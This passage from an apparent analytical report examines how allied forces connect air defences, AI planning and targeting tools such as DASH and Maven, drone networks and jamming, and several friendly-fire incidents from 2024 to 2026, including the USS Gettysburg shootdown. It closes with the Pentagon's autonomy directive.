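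Poland ordered IBCS in 2018 and declared its first Patriot batteries with the system ready for basic operations in December 2024. It also plans to connect its shorter-range defences, which use a British-designed missile. This will test IBCS's main promise better than adding another Patriot battery would, because the weapons come from different countries and makers. Poland's upper and lower layers of defence will then share command software, so a single fault could affect both.

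### Machine-made plans

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies and military staff solve the same planning problems. Each solution is a "course of action", a plan that matches aircraft and weapons to tasks. The table gives the published results of the second and third experiments.

| | Military staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
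| DASH-2, quality | About equal to the AI tools | About equal to the staff |
| DASH-3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH-3, workable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

In DASH-2, the tools produced plans quickly, but many were unworkable. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the tools worked 400 times as fast as the staff, but reported that some of their plans would have failed. In Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the Air Force said that one algorithm's solutions were 70 per cent valid and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, somebody would have to find about 90 unusable solutions for each problem.

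The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted an enthusiastic Air Force press release with the more cautious view of Major General Robert Claude, who stressed that a person still had to decide whether a plan was right.

The third experiment is stronger evidence. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes, and Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one tool had produced more plans than the staff and made fewer errors.

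The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure covers all the staff's plans. The winner of any contest has probably had some luck, so the Air Force would learn more by choosing one tool in advance and testing it on new problems. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because computers are good at keeping track of fuel and timing. A program could also have caught the planners' double-booking of aircraft in January 1991.

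A commander who asks for ten plans still has to check them. If each plan independently has a 97 per cent chance of being workable, the chance that at least one is unworkable is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. A plan can also be workable on its own but need a tanker that another headquarters has already claimed. Faster planning at each headquarters could make such clashes more frequent unless the tools share one list of available aircraft.

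The Air Force planned three more experiments for 2026. In September, Henley (2026) described a two-week trial in which a Space Force officer or enlisted member led a crew of battle managers and software developers.

### Maven in use

The American military already uses AI for targeting, and not only in experiments. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to use machine learning to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system puts data from many sources on one map and helps staff pass targets to units that can attack them. In 2025, NATO bought a version for its operational headquarters.

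The XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through repeated exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using it could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison rests largely on the corps's own judgement, and other technology also improved over those two decades. A staff of 20 would also struggle to do the work by hand if Maven failed.

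Maven's accuracy depended heavily on conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified tanks in images 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Developers have had more than two years since then to improve the algorithms. The drop in snow still matters for integration, because headquarters staff who see a "tank" label on a map may not know what the weather was like when the camera took the picture.

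American forces used AI tools in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the tools sorted large amounts of data in seconds and that people made the final decisions on what to strike. The Washington Post reported that one of these tools, Maven, had proposed hundreds of targets. These accounts show that Maven could work at the scale of a major air campaign, but they give little basis for judging how often it was wrong or whether the people approving its proposals had time to catch mistakes.

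### One data layer for the Army

The Army is also replacing the networks that its divisions use to command troops. The new system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), has four layers. Radios and satellites move information, computers store it, a shared data layer organises it, and applications display it. If the data layer works, an artillery officer and a supply officer will see the same position for a unit without copying it between programs.

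A security fault also reaches further when systems share a data layer. In September 2025 an Army technology official rated an early prototype, built by a team led by the defence company Anduril, "very high risk". According to the official's memo, which Reuters reported in October, the Army could not control which data each user saw, track what users did or verify that the software was secure. Anyone with access to the prototype could potentially reach all its applications and data, whatever their clearance. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code.

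Anduril said the memo described an outdated version, and the Army said it had dealt with the problems. Finding such faults early is one reason to build prototypes, and the finished system may still be safe. But the memo shows that a team can connect applications quickly and leave the controls between them for later. Without those controls, an intruder on a network that handles targets might change a friendly unit's position as well as read it.

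GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) found that the Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 financial year, but had no detailed schedule of which units would receive the system and when. The Army had put costs through 2026 at about $3.3 billion and had not yet estimated the total. The report credited the Army with collecting soldiers' comments through monthly tests and changing the equipment in response. This is much closer to the method Jeffrey Ding recommended than to the way the Army bought Patriot.

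Testers at one event in early 2026 judged the radio and satellite links resilient and effective, but noted that nobody had pushed them to full capacity. They did not test the data layer under broken or intermittent connections, leaving that for later. The Army is also trying two software packages in two divisions and wants all units to be able to reach the same data with either one. Using two packages makes the connections harder to maintain but gives the Army an alternative if one fails.

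### Boats and drones from different makers

Uncrewed vehicles often combine a hull from one company with control software from another. Reuters described two failures in US Navy tests of drone boats off California in 2025. In one, a software fault stalled a boat, and a second boat from a different maker hit it and jumped over its deck. In the other, a crewed boat was towing a drone boat when the drone's engine suddenly accelerated. The crewed boat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

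People familiar with the tests blamed human error and software problems, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. Testing each company's product separately could easily have missed such a fault. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers.

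In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials realised that one operator could not control so many machines separately. In 2024 they chose Anduril, L3Harris and a smaller firm, Swarm Aero, to develop software that would let hundreds or thousands of vehicles from different makers work as a group. Four other companies worked on keeping the vehicles connected when an enemy jammed some of their links.

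By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received hundreds of systems instead of the thousands it had promised. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's spoken or written instructions into tasks for a mixed group of drones.

Such software could let one person supervise more machines, since the commander would direct the group rather than each drone. But orders in ordinary language can be misunderstood. In 2003, the order "Bring your launchers to ready" was clear to the officer who gave it, but the battery still fired. An orchestrator could reduce this danger by showing the commander what each drone will do before any moves, although reading the list would use some of the time the software saved.

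### What allies cannot share

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, predicted in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI would make coalitions harder to run. Joint operations would be harder because allies differ in how much AI they have and in what they will let it do, and they may refuse to share the data it needs. AI would also complicate decisions, since it speeds up a crisis while allied governments still need time to consult one another, and an enemy could use faked images or messages to make them distrust each other.

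GAO's 2025 audit supports the first prediction. Once American officials mark information as closed to all foreigners, other officials find the marking hard to remove, even when sharing would help the United States. The auditors heard of one database with this marking that was critical to cooperation with Australia and Britain, the other members of the AUKUS security partnership. The military services can classify data but lack the authority to move it between networks with different levels of secrecy. Staff told GAO that this caused some of the longest delays.

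The United States cannot remove every obstacle by changing its own rules. It may have agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, but if those two have no agreement with each other, officials cannot put them on the same network. In a coalition of ten, the United States belongs to only nine of the 45 pairs of countries. The other 36 pairs must make their own arrangements or join a common one.

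Lin-Greenberg's argument about decisions has been tested less, but simple arithmetic suggests that it is right about what takes the most time. If staff need 19 minutes to make a plan and allied governments need two hours to approve it, a tool that cuts planning to one minute reduces the total from 139 minutes to 121, or by 13 per cent. Allies could save more time by agreeing in advance which kinds of target a commander may attack without asking, as they already do for some air defence. The pressure to do so will probably grow as planning gets faster.

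Trials have shown that allies can overcome some of the technical obstacles. In April 2023 the AUKUS countries flew drones and drove ground vehicles together in southern England. They exchanged machine-learned models for recognising targets and retrained them during flight, so each country could use the others' work without necessarily receiving all the original data. But a flaw in one country's model could also pass to the other two. Later that year the three countries tested robotic vehicles in Australia while other teams attacked the vehicles' communications and navigation.

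NATO's Formidable Shield exercise in May 2025 involved older kinds of equipment. Allied forces practised joint command in live air and missile defence drills, and two American destroyers fired at ballistic missile targets. Such practice is valuable, but planners choose the participants and arrange permissions beforehand, so an exercise can run smoothly even if the same countries would need weeks to agree on sharing data in a crisis.

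### Central networks and units that can fight alone

Supporters of closer connections can point to weaknesses in isolated units. Cutting a unit off from the network protects it from some failures, but a battery that relies only on its own radar may run out of missiles while a neighbour has plenty. It also has fewer ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

Advocates of looser forces want each unit to have its own sensors, supplies and authority to act, and to use the network without depending on it. Their case is strongest against an enemy who can jam radios, destroy headquarters or corrupt shared data. The US Army takes this danger seriously, and in October 2025 it asked companies for a "smaller and more agile" IBCS design that would survive better, according to Schere (2025), in *Army wants smaller, more agile design for IBCS architecture*.

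The choice between connected and independent batteries depends on how often the network fails and how badly units perform without it. Suppose connected batteries stop 90 per cent of attacking drones when the network works, but only 50 per cent when it fails, because their crews have come to rely on it. Independent batteries always stop 70 per cent. If every raid is the same size, the connected batteries stop more drones overall as long as the network works in more than half of the raids.

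An enemy, however, will try to break the network before the largest raid. If the network works during nine raids of 10 drones each but fails before a tenth raid of 200, the connected force lets through 9 drones in the small raids and 100 in the large one, a total of 109. The independent force lets through 87 across all ten raids, so the connected force does worse even though its network was available for nine of them.

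If practising without the network raises the connected crews' performance during a failure from 50 to 65 per cent, they then let through 79 drones in total, fewer than the independent force. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for IBCS or NGC2. To settle the argument, the Army would have to measure how well crews who are used to the network fight in the hours after they lose it.

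Connection does not always mean central control, either. Because IBCS lets launchers use any radar on the network, a battery can keep fighting after losing its own radar, which an unconnected Patriot battery cannot do. This is the kind of slack that Rochlin and Demchak wanted. But every operations centre runs the same software, so spare radars and launchers offer no protection against a software fault that affects every centre.

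A drone with a good enough computer can keep fighting without a radio link, which makes it more tempting to let units fight alone. In a collection from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Jules Hurst warns that machine-learned software is reliable only in conditions like those it was trained in, and that it may keep repeating a mistake that a person would notice. A human crew that loses contact can reconsider its last orders when the situation looks wrong, but a drone's designers have to decide in advance which changes should make it stop, and test whether it detects them with the link switched off.

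## Coordination in combat, 2022 to 2026: Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Gulf

Recent wars have exposed connected forces to pressures absent from test ranges. In April 2024, forces from five countries defended Israel against a large Iranian attack with no reported loss of a friendly aircraft. But between February 2024 and December 2026, crews fired on friendly aircraft in at least four incidents in the Red Sea and the Gulf. In Ukraine, soldiers have often jammed their own side's drones.

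### The defence of Israel in April 2024

On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, by the Israeli military's count. American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped Israel stop them.

US Central Command linked the defenders. Israel had moved into Central Command's area of responsibility in 2021, so its officers already dealt with the same headquarters as several Arab air forces. American satellites and radars warned of launches, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had passed on intelligence.

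The defenders divided the work mostly by place and type of target. American and British fighters engaged the drones well east of Israel, including over Syria and Iraq. Jordanian forces, with French help, shot down objects that entered Jordan's airspace. Two American destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean fired at ballistic missiles, and Israel's long-range interceptors engaged most of the others. Central Command said American forces destroyed more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles.

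The Israeli military said that the defenders had intercepted 99 per cent of the weapons, which would mean that about three out of 320 got through. But ABC News, citing an American official, reported that nine missiles had hit two air bases. American officials also said that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed at launch or in flight. If some 60 arrived and nine got through, the defenders stopped about 85 per cent of the ballistic missiles they faced. This is still a very good result, and the damage was slight, though falling debris seriously injured a young girl.

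The defenders had some advantages they could not count on in another war. They had expected an attack for nearly two weeks, since an Israeli strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus on 1 April. The drones took several hours to reach Israel, which gave fighter crews time to get into position. Israel, Jordan, Iraq and Lebanon also closed their airspace to civil flights, so crews, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, did not have to pick out hostile tracks among airliners.

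Much of the success came from shared warning and deconfliction. A Jordanian pilot did not need an Israeli radar track to fire, or even a link to an Israeli battery, as long as each country kept to its own area. This is good evidence that a coalition can fight well without joining all its weapons into one system, at least when it has time to prepare and the enemy comes from a known direction.

### How Ukrainian forces jam their own drones

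In Ukraine, soldiers on the same side often work close together on the same radio frequencies, which makes it much harder to keep their signals apart. A small attack drone usually depends on one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video it sends back. A jammer transmits noise on those frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Ukrainian and Russian troops use many of the same commercial radio parts, so a jammer that protects a truck from Russian drones can also bring down a Ukrainian drone flying past.

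Distance matters as much as power. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so in open country, with similar aerials, the strength of the jamming compared with the pilot's signal is roughly:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If a pilot transmits at 1 watt from 8 kilometres away and a friendly truck with a 10-watt jammer is 2 kilometres from the drone, the jamming reaches the drone 160 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. With a 1-watt jammer, it would still be 16 times as strong. Hills, better aerials and radios that change frequency rapidly alter these figures, but a nearby friendly jammer can easily do more harm than a distant Russian one.

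The Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In early 2025 its researchers estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which pilots fly through video goggles, failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served with a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43 per cent of his unit's flights hit their targets. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included requests the unit had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. None of these figures shows how often Ukraine's own jamming, rather than Russia's, was responsible for the failures.

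Pilots also have to avoid interfering with one another's video. If two use the same channel, one may lose the picture or see through the other's camera. With six usable channels and flights of 20 minutes, a sector can run at most 18 flights an hour. If friendly jammers block those channels for a third of the time, the limit drops to 12. Units therefore agree on who uses which channel and when jammers stay off, much as the air tasking order divides up airspace.

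Shared software makes these agreements easier to keep. Delta, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, combines drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one map. The government formally adopted it in 2023, and the defence ministry extended it across the armed forces in 2025. Crews can enter their drone missions in it, so neighbouring units and jammer operators know what is flying. But a soldier who hears a drone approaching has only seconds to react and will probably switch on the jammer without checking.

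Both armies have also tried to get around radio jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Others use onboard software to finish an attack after losing the radio link, which makes it harder for a pilot to call off a mistaken attack.

### The Hessen and an American drone

In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen joined a European Union mission to protect merchant ships in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The ship's crew soon fired missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to a Business Insider article that Ubiratã Online republished.

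German press reports said that the crew had received no friendly identification from the drone and had asked allies whether it was theirs, but nobody claimed it. The Reaper apparently belonged to an American operation separate from the international missions protecting ships. If so, asking allies was a sensible precaution, but it could work only if they knew about every friendly flight. By chance, a second fault saved the drone after this failure to identify it.

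### The USS Gettysburg, 21 December 2024

Ten months later, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from their own group, although both the ship and the fighter had Link 16 and Mode 5 IFF. The cruiser was escorting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and commanded the group's air and missile defence. In December 2025, the Navy released its 152-page investigation, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times describes the investigation in detail.

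The table combines information from Air Force Times with a chronology in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), which Wing Commander Dhruv Shukla of the Indian Air Force based on the investigation. Times are in UTC, three hours behind local time, so it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the shots were fired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off to defend the group, all with working data links |
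| 18:15 | The Gettysburg's crew report losing Link 16, which returns just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | Strike aircraft take off for Yemen |
| 18:21 | The crew of an E-2D radar aircraft report three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike crews report releasing their weapons, and the E-2D crew track eight more threats |
| 21:09 | The crews of two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
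| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft is back, but fighter patrols, tankers and the E-2D are still flying |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg's crew detect two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | The crew announce an engagement and fire, then fire at the second track about 40 seconds later |

Air Force Times places the two launches about a minute later, between 23:25 and 23:26. Either way, the crew fired the first missile no more than two or three minutes after detecting the aircraft.

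The two tracks were F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first had been refuelling other aircraft, including the second. It was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and had switched off its electronic-warfare equipment for landing. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. When the missile turned towards them, both ejected and survived.

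The second crew were five nautical miles behind. They saw the explosion and the next launch, then accelerated and turned. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them after its motor burned out. The Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The ship's own helicopter was coming in to land, and nobody had told the helicopter's crew about the engagement. The flash of the first launch flooded their night-vision goggles, and they were still close by when the second missile left the ship.

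#### Identification and radar

In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 faults a day in the ship's IFF. In the last five hours before it, the system failed and the crew reset it five times, but nobody reported those failures to the group's commanders. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies did not match the tracks that the ship was sharing with others. According to TWZ, the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the IFF was not working.

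This changed what a missing reply meant. In an invented example, half of the unidentified contacts approaching a ship are friendly, hostile contacts never reply, and friendly ones fail to reply 2 per cent of the time. A silent contact then has about a 2 per cent chance of being friendly. If the ship's equipment shows only half of the replies it should, the chance rises to about 34 per cent. The crew would see the same blank display in both cases, so it needs to know the condition of its IFF as well as the result of a query.

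Link 16 offered another way to recognise the jets, because aircraft on the link can broadcast their position and identity. The three-hour outage had ended about two hours before the shots, so it alone does not explain the shootdown. But the link had worked poorly for weeks, and the investigators also found faults in how the ship handled these position reports.

The Gettysburg also had reduced radar coverage until shortly before the engagements, because Aegis cruisers limit their main radar's coverage while a helicopter lands. The E-2D overhead was having radar trouble too. The landing precaution had reduced the cruiser's coverage while its other means of identification were unreliable, which is close to the kind of interaction Perrow described.

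Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation months before the Navy released its findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that the ship's missile system will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply, but that IFF replies, aircraft position reports and electronic-warfare reports were all getting stuck in the ship's command software. If he is right, the safeguard was working but never received the reply that would have blocked the shot.

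Eyer also wrote that one operator had received a reply identifying the jet as friendly before the helicopter landing. When full radar coverage returned, the jet reappeared and someone labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button rather than saying so, and the report got stuck. Eyer relied on unnamed informants, so these details should be treated with caution. The Navy later supported part of his account when an officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not only the Gettysburg.

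A fleet-wide software fault is a common-mode failure, so a commander has less reason to rely on having several Aegis ships nearby. But because the ships share the fault, one correction can help many of them. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ.

#### Plans, training and authority

Working equipment would probably have prevented the shootdown, but a list of the aircraft still in the air might have done so too. Fighter crews did not recall anyone from the Gettysburg's air-defence team attending the strike briefing. The cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters, the joint engagement zones and the distances at which one unit would hand over a target to another.

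The plan changed when the Houthis responded sooner than expected and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft and tankers to defense. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, enough that he called his superiors. Later, crew members on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they labeled the two Super Hornets "unknown". A shift change was also under way at about the time the fighters returned.

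The carrier and cruiser had little practice at handling such changes together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One member of the strike group told investigators that they never had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

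An officer on the carrier controlled the fighters, while the air defence commander on the cruiser controlled missile defence. Under a system called command by negation, subordinates could act on their own judgement unless a superior stopped them. This saves time, but to stop a mistake, a superior has to notice it, understand it and speak up before the missile arrives.

A military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly tracks where the cruiser had reported a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the group's admiral, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The two launches were about 40 seconds apart, so an order that late could not have stopped either launch. An immediate "hold fire" might have helped the second crew, since that order also applies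 to missiles already in the air.

Eyer wrote that at least one woman on the carrier had broadcast that the jet was friendly, but that the warning did not get through. As on the Vincennes and in the 1994 shootdown, someone had useful information that did not stop the people about to fire.

The investigators put much of the responsibility on the cruiser's captain. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses poor joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning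 that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

The finding about information is fair to the group as a whole but slightly harsh on the people in the cruiser's control room, who could not use a friendly track on another ship's display unless somebody told them about it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame and wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group.

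Shukla concludes that airspace control and air defence should come under one authority, which should also check that every unit's links work. Closer central control could have helped that night, because someone would have had the job of matching returning aircraft to the cruiser's tracks. But central control depends on communications, and the cruiser had just spent three hours without Link 16. A regular voice report listing the aircraft still flying would have been a useful backup, as would a rule requiring stronger evidence before firing whenever the IFF was faulty.

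The ships had not shared their plans properly, yet the crew relied too heavily on Link 16 and IFF to show them which aircraft were friendly. People made the decision to fire, although software faults had also helped hide the jets' identity.

The strike group defended itself successfully that night, destroying two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the shootdown, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Besides the loss of the aircraft, Shukla writes, the mistake led to a sharp cut in flying and to more restrictive missile-defence procedures, so the group had less air power available while it worked out what had gone wrong.

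### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake, and Kuwait accepted responsibility.

The Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with early findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles and hit all three US F-15s. Many people had previously taken "air defences" to mean missile batteries. Reuters could not independently verify the Journal's report, according to Zougla's Greek news report *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Investigators were still checking whether ground-based systems had played a part, according to Up in the Sky's Dutch account, *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door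 toedoen van één F-18* (2026).

Shortly before the shootdown, an Iranian drone had got through Kuwaiti defences and killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in a port. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*, a source told the Journal that the Kuwaitis were already on edge when their radar detected jets coming towards them. A former American pilot was still puzzled by the shootdown, because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent it.

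Stress may explain why someone fired quickly, but not why that person believed the aircraft were Iranian. The F-15Es' IFF might have failed, or the Kuwaiti side might not have had the right codes. A controller might have sent the pilot after the wrong tracks, or nobody might have passed on the Americans' route. Each of these problems would need a different fix. If one pilot did fire three times, investigators also need to know how much time passed between the shots and whether anyone tried to stop him after the first.

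*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data still listed the three F-15E losses as friendly fire in September 2026. That label doesn't explain why friendly forces fired. Without final findings on the cause, there is no good basis for blaming automation, and the Journal's account points to a pilot.

The US Air Force has begun looking for broader lessons from the war. Air University's *Epic Fury*, a list of research topics named after the American operation, describes efforts to join command and control for air and missile defence as "ad-hoc" and proposes research on how to build this into permanent systems. Crews evidently found some ways to connect their equipment during the fighting, but allies who arrive later may not know about such temporary arrangements.

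### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and an uncrewed American boat rescued him. Two days later, Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The full investigation was still under way.

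The F-16 was one of two jets intercepting Iranian drones. Several senior American commanders at first heard that an Iranian missile had hit it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy USA zestrzeliły własny F-16 nad cieśniną Ormuz*, a Polish report relaying Fox News. The mistake was understandable because, at around the same time, Iran had launched a cruise missile and fired an anti-aircraft missile at an American drone nearby. But American intelligence saw no sign of a launch at the fighter, and intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking who had shot it down.

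Another American fighter crew might have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian missile, according to a New York Times story cited in *CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит в результате ошибочной атаки* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Central Command has not confirmed this or said whether the other crew checked IFF, what Link 16 showed them, or what part software played in choosing the target.

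An American official told CNN that near misses of this kind had been "common" in the strait. The official explains in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* that crews have to fly close to drones and missiles to stop them, which makes it hard to tell the objects apart. A radar beam three degrees wide is about a kilometre across at a distance of 20 kilometres, so a fighter chasing a drone can easily be in the same beam as its target. The radar can still separate them by distance and speed, but this becomes harder as the fighter closes in and matches the drone's course.

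If near misses were common, the shootdown was probably not an isolated mistake. The Air Force could also learn from them without waiting for another loss, by comparing what crews saw in each case and checking whether the same link, display or procedure kept causing trouble.

On the day of the preliminary assessment, the Pentagon also announced that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in official language. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said there was nothing friendly about such incidents. The new term could make records harder to search, because most people would also use it for an attack on the wrong building or on civilians.

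### The cases compared

The table includes both successes and failures. The fourth column is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and final findings could change the last two entries.

| Case | What failed | Did automation contribute? | Too little integration or misplaced trust? | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, April 2024 | Nine missiles reportedly hit air bases | No known role in the failures | Neither; shared warning and separate areas worked well | Nearly all of some 320 weapons failed or were stopped |
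| Drones in Ukraine | Friendly jammers blocked radio links | Yes, jammers affect friendly and enemy drones alike | Too little integration | 43% of one unit's flights hit their targets |
| Hessen, February 2024 | Allies did not identify an American drone | Unknown | Probably too little integration | The crew shot down two hostile drones soon afterwards |
| Gettysburg, December 2024 | IFF, position reports, radar cover, shared plans and voice warnings | Yes, through identification software, but people decided to fire | Both | The group destroyed two cruise missiles and two drones |
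| F-15Es, March 2026 | Identification, for reasons not yet public | No public evidence | Unknown | No published count of safe encounters |
| F-16, December 2026 | Another American aircraft targeted it | No public evidence | Unknown | American forces protected more than 4,000 merchant ships |

Automation clearly contributed to one of the four attacks on friendly aircraft, though the decision to fire was not automated. This does not show that automation is safe, because the two most recent investigations have not yet explained what happened, and crews may have prevented other automation errors that never became public.

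The successes in the last column are also poor denominators. Many of the 4,000 protected ships may have passed without an attack, so they can't be counted as 4,000 correct decisions about whether to fire. To estimate how dangerous the strait was for American pilots, Central Command would need to count how often friendly aircraft came within range of a crew that was ready to shoot.

The measured risk of friendly fire also depends on what is counted. Around the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group is known to have destroyed four hostile weapons and fired at two friendly aircraft, so a third of those six targets were friendly. That figure is alarming for a commander deciding whether to trust the next engagement. The risk per flight, which is what a pilot wants to know, was much lower because the group's aircraft had flown many times without anyone shooting at them. But an average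 over all those flights would understate the danger to a pilot returning on the one night when the ship's IFF kept failing.

Published cases are not a fair sample either. The Gettysburg shootdown led to a 152-page investigation, but a crew that recognises a friendly aircraft and holds fire may leave only a line in a log. As with the Black Hawk shootdown, researchers would need records of uneventful days to tell whether the cruiser's crew did anything unusual that night.

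## Rules and safeguards for fielding autonomous systems together, 2012 to 2026

Most rules for autonomous weapons apply to one weapon at a time and leave commanders to find out what happens when several weapons, perhaps from several countries, operate together. Testing the Gettysburg's missiles alone would have left a similar gap, because it would not have found the faults in identification and planning that led the crew to fire at friendly fighters.

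### The American directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the Department of Defense replaced with a revision of the same title (2023). Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

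The directive's main purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including friendly and civilian aircraft. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. They must retest it after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. A weapon needs a new senior review if a change in algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside its earlier approval.

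Some of this could apply to a combined force. Testers could count neighbouring friendly systems as part of the realistic conditions. Before fielding, the senior officials must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use, which would include an ally's new jammer. But no clause requires the services to test separately bought systems together. If one unit updates its software, its testers must check that unit's safety features but need not check whether the update disrupts a neighbouring battery.

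The exemptions widen this gap. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, such as drones. The 2012 version covered weapons at the base or on board the ship, and the 2023 revision added "networked defense", which includes weapons some distance from the base they protect. Jammers and other non-lethal weapons that act on equipment also skip the review, and drones that carry only sensors are outside the directive. Air-defence weapons still have to pass ordinary tests and purchasing approvals, but the systems most likely to share airspace with allies skip the one review in which senior officials might ask about other systems operating nearby.

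The 2023 revision also dropped a rule about lost links. In 2012, if a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was meant to attack only targets that a person had chosen, its designers had to ensure that it would not choose new ones after losing contact. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous, so it would need senior approval or an exemption.

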